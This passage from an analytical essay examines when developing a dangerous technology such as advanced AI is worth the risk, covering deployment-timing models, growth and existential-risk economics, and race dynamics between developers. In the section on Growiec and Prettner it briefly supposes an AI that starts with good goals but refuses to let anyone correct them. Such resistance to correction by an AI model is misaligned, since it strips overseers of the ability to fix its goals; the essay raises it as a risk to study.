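Dangers that the technology neither increases nor reduces drop out of the formula, because they lower both chances of survival by the same proportion. They do matter if we compare humanity's expected survival time instead. With constant hazards, this is $1/h_0$ years if humanity abstains and $(1-r)/h_1$ years if it develops the technology, so the limit on $r$ is $1-h_1/h_0$, or 90% in the example. An extra danger of 0.1% a year that the technology could not affect would lower this limit to 45%, because something else would probably destroy humanity before it had benefited much from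 the protection.

Estimates of the background hazard vary widely. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, notes that the Stern Review on the economics of climate change used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. For engineered pandemics alone, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives a yearly extinction risk of 0.00016% from the forecasts of superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and 0.02286% from those of experts in the field. Both figures apply once people can engineer such a pathogen. If a technology completely ended this danger, its highest acceptable transition risk over a century would be 0.016% using the superforecasters' figure and 2.3% using the experts'. A technology with a 1% transition risk would therefore be worth developing if the experts are right, but far too dangerous if the superforecasters are.

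### When to wait

Deploying a technology today may be safer than never deploying it, and waiting may be safer still. Binder (2021) included the option of waiting in what Bostrom calls a minimalist timing model. In the model, humanity can deploy a superintelligent system at any time, and its only aim is to maximise the chance of reaching lasting safety. Humanity reaches it if the system is aligned, meaning that it acts as its makers intend, and otherwise everyone dies. Binder points out that the same trade-off arises in biology and geoengineering.

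Let $p(t)$ be the chance that a deployment at time $t$ succeeds, and $d$ the background hazard. To reach safety, humanity must survive until the deployment and the deployment must succeed, so the overall chance is

$$W(t)=e^{-dt}\,p(t), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{W'(t)}{W(t)}=\frac{p'(t)}{p(t)}-d.$$

Waiting helps as long as the chance of success, $p$, grows at a proportional rate higher than the background hazard rate. Since $p$ cannot exceed 1, waiting is right whenever another year would raise $p$ by more percentage points than the yearly hazard.

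Now suppose that the transition risk starts at $r_0$ and falls exponentially at a rate $g$, so that $p(t)=1-r_0e^{-gt}$. If $r$ is the risk at a given moment, the chance of success is growing at a proportional rate of $gr/(1-r)$. Setting this equal to $d$ gives the risk at which to deploy:

$$r^*=\frac{d}{d+g}.$$

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and the transition risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should deploy when the transition risk has fallen to about 1%, or to about 9% if the background hazard is 1% a year. In the first table in this comparison, a risk of 8.6% over a century was acceptable only because the alternative was to abstain for the whole century.

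For a starting risk of 20%, the model gives these chances of reaching safety:

| Years of waiting | Transition risk at deployment | Overall chance with a 0.1% background hazard | Overall chance with a 1% background hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 91.7% | 83.8% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 95.4% | 79.7% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 96.1% | 73.3% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 95.0% | 60.6% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 90.5% | 36.8% |

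At the lower hazard, the best delay is about 30 years. Humanity then has a 97% chance of surviving the wait and a 99% chance of a successful deployment, or 96% overall. Deploying 20 years too early would reduce the overall chance by more than four percentage points, while deploying 20 years too late would reduce it by only one. Humanity could wait over 220 years before its chances fell below those of deploying at once. At the higher hazard, the best delay is only about eight years, and waiting more than 19 years is worse than deploying at once.

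The answer may be less simple if the risk doesn't fall exponentially. If safety research made no progress for 20 years and then a breakthrough raised the chance of success from 80% to 95%, Binder's rule applied year by year would favour deploying immediately, even though waiting for the breakthrough would give a 93% chance of success overall. Binder notes that the rule only identifies local improvements, so we have to compare all possible deployment dates.

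The model also assumes that success ends every other danger. If success ended only half of the background hazard, only that half would be a reason to hurry, because humanity would face the rest whether or not it waited. In the first case, humanity should then deploy the technology at a risk of 0.5% instead of 1%.

### Dangers and discoveries during the wait

Some of the danger of waiting may come from the technology itself. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. Training a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. A pause removes that danger, but not the danger from models already in use.

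Gan calculates the value of a short pause, per month, as

$$mA-w.$$

Waiting is worthwhile as long as $mA > w$, where $A$ is the cumulative hazard still ahead, $m$ is the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces it, and $w$ is the monthly hazard of standing still. This is Binder's rule in another form. The chance of getting through the hazard ahead is $e^{-A}$, so when research shrinks $A$ at a proportional rate $m$, that chance grows at a proportional rate $mA$.

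In Gan's main scenario, a one-month pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.117. From about the 16th month, pausing does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. If safety research produces nothing, a pause only adds risk.

Pausing for a year at the start and moving computing power from capability research to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Both numbers depend on judgements by the AI Futures Project, which Gan says are not estimates, and the 75% is much higher than most surveys of researchers suggest. The results on timing are more informative. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless, pausing in the tenth month leaves a risk of 27%, only slightly lower than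 the 30% left by pausing at the start.

People can also learn how dangerous a technology is by waiting. In one of his 2026 models, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows whether a finished AI system has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, a 99% chance or something in between. Researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, and a more dangerous system fails more often. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a fixed date. Bostrom measures success by the interests of existing people. The plan's advantage doesn't depend on that measure, but it does require decision-makers who are willing to delay when a test fails.

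### Who bears the background risk

Binder warns that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants and ideals, than about humanity's. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war may face a much higher hazard than humanity does, since most such wars would leave survivors elsewhere. If it puts its own hazard at 1% a year and safety improves by 10% a year, it will be willing to deploy the technology at a risk of 9%. Humanity, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, should wait until the risk falls to 1%.

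Binder concludes from this that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk. Suppose a government's system has a 25% chance of killing everyone, so the government won't deploy it. If a published technique lowers the chance to 8%, the government will.

Whether this makes humanity less safe depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the government would have reached a 9% risk through its own research a few years later and deployed then, the technique has made the launch slightly safer. But it does harm if a more careful developer would have deployed a system with a 1% risk in the meantime. So Binder's warning is a reason to consider who will use a technique before publishing it, but a weak reason for keeping safety research secret in general.

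### The argument from certain extinction

The model has a more awkward consequence if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero. Without the technology, humanity will then certainly go extinct eventually, while deploying it gives some chance of lasting safety. The model therefore implies that humanity should deploy it sooner or later, however dangerous it is. Even a 99% chance of killing everyone would be better than never deploying it.

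Choosing the gamble is absurd over any period people normally plan for. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years if it abstains and a 1% chance if it gambles. The gamble becomes the safer option only after about 4,600 years. The model counts only whether humanity reaches lasting safety, so it gives no value to thousands of good years that end in extinction.

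Counting those years would make little difference, however. Under permanent abstention, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, while a 1% chance of a billion years has an expected value of ten million years. Someone who simply added up good years would therefore still prefer the gamble.

The result follows from assuming that the danger stays above a fixed level forever without the technology and disappears forever if the technology succeeds. If even a small constant hazard remained after success, extinction would eventually be certain either way, and the choice would depend on how long humanity could expect to last. In the earlier example, if a hazard of 0.01% remained after success, developing the technology would be worthwhile only if the risk of doing so were below 90%.

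The assumption that the danger can never fall without the technology is hard to defend. Natural risks are far below 0.1% a year. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* concludes that an external catastrophe is highly unlikely to annihilate life on Earth in the next billion years. Less destructive events could still end humanity, but Ord's estimate for all natural risks is a thousandth of 0.1% a year. Almost all of a 0.1% annual hazard would therefore have to come from human activity, which people can change.

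The highest acceptable transition risk falls sharply if the danger can end in other ways. These figures assume that a successful deployment would remove all risk:

| Background hazard without the technology | Chance of surviving indefinitely | Highest acceptable transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year for ever | 0% | anything below 100% |
| 0.1% a year at first, halving every century | 87% | 13% |
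| 0.1% a year for 50 years, then none | 95% | 5% |

Nobody knows which row is right, but we can also ask how likely an alternative has to be. Suppose that each year there is a chance $\lambda$ that something else ends the danger, such as a reliable defence, a lasting treaty or a safe version of the same technology. If this chance and the background hazard $d$ are both constant, the probability that the rescue comes before a catastrophe is

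$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+d}.$$

A very small chance of rescue can make waiting better than the most extreme gambles, but moderate gambles require a larger chance. With a background hazard of 0.1%, a rescue chance of 1 in 100,000 a year makes waiting as good as a gamble with a 99% risk. The chance has to be 0.1% a year to match a gamble with a 50% risk, and 0.4% a year to match one with a 20% risk.

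*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. If humanity kept this whole chance while abstaining, the highest acceptable transition risk would be 95% or 90%, which still permits terrible gambles. Abstaining might also reduce the chance. The post mentions a benign single authority in control of the world as one route to long-term survival, and abstaining from AI would close that route if creating such an authority requires advanced AI.

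A better objection is that humanity can wait and develop the technology once it is safer. If a technology has a 99% chance of killing everyone, reducing this to 98% would double the chance of survival. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, that improvement would be worth waiting almost 700 years for. The more dangerous a technology is, the more valuable a small improvement becomes. So even if abstaining for ever makes extinction certain, that is a reason to find a way out of danger eventually, not to take the first one available. Deploying a technology that is 99% likely to be fatal would be right only if its safety would never improve and nothing else would ever help, and nobody is in a position to know that.

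### An early attempt to add up both sides

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese compares the risks of building superintelligence sooner or later. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Ord's estimate of 10% for the century seemed too low to him because it allows for much future safety work, and 90% seemed too high because researchers had already done some. McAleese also guesses that each further year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take roughly 50 years.

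To estimate the risk of waiting, McAleese uses Ord's figures for existential catastrophe over a century. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Natural pandemics have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, as do all natural risks combined. The total is about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the yearly gain from safety research. McAleese says that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without much added risk, which would be about 3% by these figures.

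The stronger argument for hurrying is that other dangerous technologies are on the way. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen man-made risks and 1 in 50 from other man-made risks. Together these come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that if these risks are larger than the risk from AI, or growing, building superintelligence sooner might reduce the total risk.

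But when to build it depends on how much each of the two totals changes during a year of delay, not on how large they are. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% adds about 0.09% a year, which is still less than a tenth of the yearly gain McAleese expects from safety research. His test is also stricter than necessary. He would favour hurrying if a year without superintelligence added more than about 1% to the other risks. When the chance of success is 50%, however, one more percentage point is a proportional gain of 2%, so by Binder's rule waiting is better at any background hazard below 2% a year.

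The case for hurrying is stronger if the other technologies will all arrive at about the same time. Building superintelligence just before them could spare humanity the whole 8% risk from them, if it removed those dangers. McAleese calls this strategy reordering and says its main problem is that it leaves less time for safety research. Suppose, using his figures, that superintelligence built now, before the other technologies, has a 50% chance of success. Building it after them would be equally safe if the extra time raised that chance to about 54.6%, which would take less than five years. Getting ahead of the other technologies is therefore worthwhile only if it brings superintelligence forward by less than about five years.

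The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that risk falls by a steady one percentage point a year. McAleese argues that diminishing returns might be offset by a growing number of researchers and by better knowledge of the systems they must make safe. But reducing a risk from 2% to 1% may be much harder than reducing it from 50% to 49%. If the risk instead fell by 2% of its current level each year, progress would start at the same rate but later become much slower. With the other dangerous technologies adding 0.09% a year, the best delay would rise from 50 years to about 120, and the overall chance of success would fall from about 96% to 86%. In both cases, waiting would be far better than launching immediately with a 50% chance of success.

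These results take the arrival of the other technologies as given. McAleese would prefer to change it through what Bostrom calls differential technological development, slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. That could give safety researchers more time without exposing humanity to the other dangers first. He admits that the coordination this requires may be difficult. Even without it, he thinks an extra year's delay might reduce the total risk, but waiting for centuries would probably be unwise.

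## Whether slower technological progress lowers total risk

McAleese's calculation compared one technology with several others already on the way. Someone worried by all of them might want all technology to advance more slowly. If every new technology adds some danger, slower progress seems bound to be safer, and its only drawback seems to be delayed prosperity.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that there is usually no trade-off between technological progress and safety, and that anyone who wants humanity to survive in the long run should typically want faster progress. The argument is strongest if the danger comes from having technologies (state risk) and weaker if it comes from developing them (transition risk).

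### When risk depends on the level of technology

In their simplest model, the hazard rate $\delta$ depends only on the overall level of technology, $A$. Each level combines dangers, such as the ability to engineer germs, with protections, such as vaccines. Technology passes through the same levels at any speed, so faster progress changes only how long humanity spends at each one. If $\dot A$ is the speed of progress, cumulative risk is

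$$\int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA .$$

Doubling the speed of technological progress halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so roughly halves cumulative risk. If humanity faces a 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe for 100 years before reaching safety, the total chance of catastrophe is 18%, compared with 9.5% if it passes through the same levels in 50 years.

Faster progress can still look like a mistake to the people living through it. Suppose that at the present rate of progress, humanity would face an existential risk of 0.1% a year for 50 years, then 0.4% a year for another 50, and then be safe.

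| Policy | Chance of catastrophe in the next 50 years | Chance of catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 4.9% | 22% |
| Twice the speed | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Stopping at today's level | 4.9% | 100% |

Doubling the speed of technological progress more than doubles the risk over the next 50 years, because dangerous levels of technology arrive sooner, but it roughly halves the total risk. Over the same 50 years, stopping progress looks just as safe as continuing at the present speed, but the risk from stopping keeps accumulating forever.

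A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, an EA Forum discussion, objected that stagnation might be better if today's risk is low and the peak ahead is very high. In that case, stagnation would be safer for a long time. If the dangerous levels carried a hazard of 4% a year instead of 0.4%, continuing at the present speed would give an 87% chance of catastrophe, and a society that stopped today would take about 2,000 years to accumulate as much risk. The claim that stopping makes catastrophe certain also assumes, like the earlier argument from certain extinction, that only new technology can reduce the danger.

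Reversing technological progress would not help much either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the arrival of modern biology again. If humanity repeated the past century often enough, one repetition would presumably end in catastrophe.

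The authors conclude that faster progress can't reduce humanity's chance of long-term survival in this model. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and if it does, faster progress brings safety closer. A permanent acceleration can even make survival possible when it otherwise wouldn't be. For example, suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and falls in inverse proportion to the level of technology. If technology grows by 1% a year, compounding, cumulative risk never exceeds 0.1, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology instead gains 1% of today's level each year, cumulative risk grows without limit, but so slowly that humanity would still have a 37% chance of surviving for two million years.

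### How wealth could reduce the danger

Nothing in the simple model implies that the hazard will fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up in the hope that the trend will reverse is a gamble. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore extend the model to include a society that can give up some consumption for safety, either by banning risky products or by paying for protections such as early detection of pandemics.

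If society consumes a share $x$ of what its technology could provide, the hazard rate is

$$\delta = \bar\delta\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta>\alpha>0,\quad \beta>1,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is a constant. In the authors' simulation, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard if society consumes everything it can. But if society keeps its consumption at the old level and devotes all the new capacity to safety, $x$ falls to a half and the hazard is half what it was before.

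A planner chooses $x$ at each moment to maximise expected welfare, with later welfare discounted. As in Aschenbrenner's earlier argument, the planner accepts the new dangers while society is poor and starts to give up consumption for safety once extra consumption matters less. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. The authors call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution increases as a country industrialises and decreases once it is rich.

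Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on the curvature of the utility function, $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare has an upper limit. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if $\gamma$ is above 1. Otherwise, consumption stays so valuable that the planner never reduces the hazard quickly enough. The paper uses 1.5, which it describes as a central estimate.

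The simulation sets today's hazard at 0.1% a year, rising for about another 25 years and then declining. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, so the leap would do more harm than good if it carried a one-off risk of more than about 1.1%.

The decline is also slow. With the model's figures, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. When Aschenbrenner posted an early version of the model as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk usually concern the next 20 to 100. Rapid growth could shorten the timetable, but a gradual rise in wealth offers little protection against a technology that may arrive within decades.

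### How far this answers Thorstad

Thorstad objected that danger in the earlier model came only from consumption. The 2024 model addresses this by making the hazard rise with technology itself, though wealth can still reduce it. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, one of a series of posts about the earlier model, defends the original assumption on the grounds that ideas in academic papers do no damage until somebody builds something. This is a fair point about nuclear weapons but less convincing for AI or dangerous germs, since the research itself can involve building the dangerous thing.

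His complaint that real governments are less prudent than the planner is harder to answer. The planner doesn't have to care much about distant generations, because the curve appears even with a discount rate of 2% a year. But the planner acts for the whole world, while a country that spends money on safety may fall behind its rivals. Growing richer doesn't remove that problem, and it also lets a country buy more weapons.

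Present spending doesn't suggest that the world is following the planner's policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. They think this figure greatly understates what the world gives up to reduce risk, because it leaves out spending that also serves other purposes and income lost to regulation. Even so, they acknowledge research arguing that policy is far from optimal by ordinary economic standards.

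Even with good policy, wealth may not be enough to prevent catastrophe. Aschenbrenner concluded in an early draft that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and research quickly becomes less productive. In the 2024 model, growth must also continue at a reasonable pace. With the simulation's values, humanity can survive indefinitely only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time.

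In both Aschenbrenner's earlier model and one the economist Charles Jones published in 2016, inventors can work on ordinary technology or on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* notes that richer societies in such models increasingly choose safety over growth, and takes this as a reason to think that, other things being equal, safety now deserves more attention than faster growth.

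### When progress itself is dangerous

A danger that comes from developing technologies may grow with the speed of progress. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed raised to the power $z$. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by $2^z$ but halves the number of years needed to cross the same levels, so it multiplies cumulative risk by

$$2^{z-1}.$$

The next table starts from an 18% chance of catastrophe at the present speed:

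| Value of $z$ | Half the speed | Present speed | Twice the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 18% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 18% | 13% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 18% | 25% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 18% | 33% |

If the risk of any given experiment is the same no matter when it takes place, $z$ is 1 and speed doesn't affect total risk. Bostrom's urn works this way if drawing balls faster doesn't change their colours. But $z$ could be higher if people who hurry have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, or lower if a single safety measure protects against many experiments. Whether going faster or slower is safer depends on $z$, which nobody has measured for technology as a whole.

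If all the danger comes from development, a society that stops permanently faces no further risk, but one that only slows down still reaches every dangerous level eventually. When $z$ is 0.5, progress at a hundredth of the present speed takes 10,000 years to cross the levels in the table and brings an 86% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 18% at the present speed and zero after a complete stop. Over the next century, however, the slower progress carries only a 2% risk.

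Stopping technological progress is no longer the safest choice once existing technologies also pose a danger. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Growing more slowly than that would reduce both prosperity and safety. According to a passage from the same version, quoted in the business publication 2PM's article *Strategy* (2026), the hazard may grow more than proportionally with the speed of progress. In that case there may be a limit to how fast humanity should go, but the safest speed is still above zero if existing technologies pose any risk.

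A positive speed can still be much slower than the present one. Suppose humanity is 100 years from safety at its present speed, existing technologies carry a risk of 0.01% a year, and development at that speed adds another 0.16% a year. Suppose also that the risk from development rises with the square of the speed.

| Speed | Years until safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the present speed | 50 | 28% |
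| Present speed | 100 | 16% |
| Half | 200 | 9.5% |
| A quarter | 400 | 7.7% |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 11% |
| A twentieth | 2,000 | 19% |
| Complete stop | never | 100% |

With these figures, humanity should slow down to a quarter of its present speed. If existing technologies and development each carried a risk of 0.1% a year, the present speed would be the safest. 2PM concludes from the paper that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely, but that would require the safest speed to be at least as high as the present speed, not just positive.

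Good policy makes faster progress safer in the 2024 model. Once society has started giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration reduces cumulative risk as long as

$$z < 1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma-1}.$$

With the simulation's values for $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. Faster progress raises the current hazard, which persuades the planner to take more precautions, and each precaution protects against everything then under development. The authors admit that their formula exaggerates this effect, because not all precautions protect so broadly. Testing wastewater for new diseases protects against any number of biological experiments, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

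### When protections don't speed up too

These results apply when everything that affects the hazard speeds up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample, in which risky technology speeds up while safety improves on a fixed schedule. The hazard in this example is the level of risky technology multiplied by a factor that falls with the square of time. If technology grows more slowly than linearly with time, the sum of the hazards is finite and humanity may survive, but if it grows faster than linearly, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

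The result also changes in the earlier example, with 50 years at an annual risk of 0.1% followed by 50 years at 0.4%, if the danger ends on a fixed date. Suppose a treaty or a new defence will remove the danger in 50 years, however fast technology advances. The chance of catastrophe is then 4.9% at the present speed and 11.8% at twice that speed, because the faster path reaches the 0.4% risk after 25 years. After the 50 years, the faster path is no safer than the slower one, so its greater earlier danger is not offset.

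Whether slowing down is safer therefore depends partly on what makes humanity safer. Vaccines and sensors may arrive sooner if all research speeds up, but building trust between governments, gaining experience with a new technology and passing laws may depend more on how many years are available.

Gan applies this accounting to the 18-month period of rapid AI progress described in the previous section, again starting from an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. One proposed rule would cut capability research from half of a laboratory's computing power to 7.7%, stretching the period to 30 months. If safety research produced nothing, the rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer with each dangerous model. If safety research produced useful knowledge, the rule would lower the probability by 15 to 71 points, depending on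 the assumptions.

A temporary pause can have the opposite effect from a steady slowdown. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learned anything during it. The early models are fairly safe, and the laboratory's computing power would keep growing during the pause, so the laboratory would pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. This result depends on $z$ being 1 for the danger from training stronger models. If that danger grew more than proportionally with speed, catching up quickly could make the pause harmful.

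In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes humanity safer largely because it brings forward the time when regulation is strict, and they don't present their results as an argument against regulation. They add that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower progress safer.

The results are also of little use for judging whether to slow one technology while the others continue. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, ends its discussion of the paper by suggesting that slower AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. That conclusion requires evidence that AI reduces more danger than it creates, which a model of technology as a whole can't provide.

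### How much extinction risk economists would accept

Other economists have asked how much extinction risk is worth accepting in return for wealth. The planners in their models maximise expected welfare, not humanity's chance of survival, so they may accept a danger even when doing so makes nobody safer.

Jones's 2016 model compares technological progress to Russian roulette. Each new idea makes people richer but has a small chance of killing everyone, no matter when they develop it. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain, the planner in this model stops progress at some finite level if $\gamma$ is above 1, because extra wealth is eventually no longer worth the risk.

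His 2024 paper, *The AI Dilemma*, applies similar reasoning to AI. Suppose a society uses AI for a chosen number of years and then stops. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% but has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and people today value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the 1% risk of losing everything offsets the 10% gain in consumption. People reach that point sooner if $\gamma$ is high, because extra consumption then loses its value faster.

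| Curvature $\gamma$ | Years before stopping | Consumption compared with today | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

Even infinite consumption would not justify a large risk of extinction when $\gamma$ is high. With the same figures, people would accept at most a 14% chance of extinction in exchange for it if $\gamma$ were 2, and 8% if $\gamma$ were 3. If $\gamma$ were 1, they would accept any risk short of certainty.

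*Faster, please!* points out an important exception in Jones's paper. People might reasonably accept much more risk if AI could help them live longer, since longer lives compensate directly for the danger of dying early. This is close to Bostrom's argument about existing people and has the same limitation for anyone who counts future generations.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing this risk would be worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations counted for nothing. So a society could be spending far too little on safety by the standards of people who have no special concern for the distant future.

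Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider dangers that appear some time after AI has taken over humanity's important decisions. For example, an AI might start with good goals but refuse to let anyone correct them when circumstances change. Their planner maximises humanity's discounted welfare, allowing for the chance of extinction. In their view, a realistic planner has a $\gamma$ above 1, would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to develop such an AI if it could not eliminate the risk.

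A simplified version of their model shows how much depends on $\gamma$. It assumes that AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 1.75% to 25% a year, and that consumption today is ten times the level needed to survive. The highest acceptable extinction risk is then:

| Curvature $\gamma$ | Discount rate of 1% a year | Discount rate of 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 5.4% |
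| 2 | 3.3% | 0.9% |

When $\gamma$ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and caring more about the future makes the planner more cautious, because extinction would lose centuries of life that would have been nearly as good without AI. When $\gamma$ is 1, welfare can rise without limit, and a planner who cares more about the future accepts slightly more risk to gain ever greater wealth.

The planner may even choose a path on which extinction is certain. At a discount rate of 1%, everything after the first 200 years accounts for only about 14% of the value of a constant, endless future. A technology that made life 16% better but was sure to end humanity after 200 years would therefore seem slightly better to the planner than going without it, although it would be the worst possible choice for someone who wants to minimise existential risk.

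Growiec and Prettner assume that humanity faces no existential risk if AI never takes over. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* criticises this kind of comparison, because stagnation isn't safe if dangerous technologies already exist. If the world without AI had a background risk of 0.1% a year, and AI removed it, the risk the planner accepts would rise from the 3.3% in the table to about 12%. The planner would accept most of that risk for the sake of greater safety. Without discounting, and with $\gamma$ above 1, safety would account for almost all of it.

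### Whether progress brings the end forward

The probability that humanity survives forever also doesn't reflect how long humanity would last before a catastrophe. Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1% and doubles every 50 years as technology advances, indefinitely. Humanity then has a 50% chance of surviving for about 170 years. If progress is twice as fast, the risk doubles every 25 years, and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving for only about 108 years. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, this acceleration doesn't change the probability of surviving forever, because catastrophe is certain either way. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that faster growth can shorten civilisation's life expectancy.

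Ord's 2024 paper *On the Value of Advancing Progress* argues that the value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end. Suppose a burst of research puts humanity permanently one year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, it skips a year at today's standard of living and gains a year at the standard it reaches just before the end. But if the end depends on reaching some dangerous technology, it also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses the skipped year and gains nothing in return.

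If humanity's last year would be ten times as good as this one, advancing progress by a year gains the equivalent of nine years like the present when the date of the end is fixed, and loses one such year when the end moves forward with technology. Advancing progress is therefore good on average if the chance that it brings the end forward is below 90%. That condition may be hard to satisfy if most existential risk is man-made. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year, so a natural end is probably a long way off. But some man-made dangers, such as a war over territory, may depend more on the date than on the level of technology.

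In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hopeful scenario, the danger fades as technology advances, and faster progress makes a catastrophe less likely ever to happen. Ord thinks people know too little about the connection between progress and extinction to assume that the danger will fade. He therefore doubts the general argument for advancing progress and suggests either studying that connection or trying to change which kinds of progress come first.

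## What not developing a technology would involve

Laboratories, companies and governments each decide for themselves whether to develop a technology, and if one abstains, another may go ahead. The risk of abstaining therefore depends on who abstains and for how long. Most of the comparisons so far instead treat humanity as a single decision-maker.

### When a rival may build it anyway

Suppose a technology carries a 5% existential risk if a careful developer builds it, 10% if a less careful rival builds it and 2% if nobody does. If the careful developer abstains and the rival builds with probability $q$, the risk is

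$$(1-q)\times 2\% + q\times 10\% = 2\% + 8\%\times q.$$

This is above 5% if $q$ is above 37.5%. In that case, the careful developer lowers the risk by building, even though it would be safest if nobody built. If the rival has only a 10% chance of building, abstaining carries a risk of 2.8% and is clearly safer.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, defends its own work in this way. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, it calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. "Regardless" means $q$ is 100%, the assumption most favourable to building.

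The calculation also assumes that the rival gives up once the careful developer starts. Suppose instead that both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first launch is dangerous. The risk is then 7.5%, and building lowers the total risk only if $q$ is above about 55%. Competition may also make both developers less careful. If it adds two percentage points to the risk of either launch, the threshold rises to 86%. If it adds three, building never lowers the total risk.

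A developer can also influence its rivals. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company makes the whole industry safer because other companies copy its safety practices when they compete for staff. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's progress leads others to race towards superintelligence, and that this harm outweighs the benefit if the practices they copy are inadequate.

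By building a technology, a careful company could plausibly make a rival safer through its example, but also make the rival more likely to build by adding competition, so the relative size of these effects matters. For example, the company's influence might cut the risk from the rival's technology from 10% to 8%, while competition raises the chance that the rival builds it from 50% to 90%. If the risk is 2% when the rival doesn't build, the total risk would rise from 6% to 7.4%, not counting any risk from the careful company's own technology.

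### Why every developer can use the argument

A developer doesn't have to be careful to use this argument. It only has to believe that it is more careful than its rivals. If two companies each put their own risk at 5% and the other's at 10%, each sees the choice like this:

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company abstains** | 2% | 10% |
| **Company builds** | 5% | 7.5% |

Each company has a reason to build if it expects the other to, and it will expect that if it knows the other is reasoning the same way. Both may then build, although both would have preferred that neither did.

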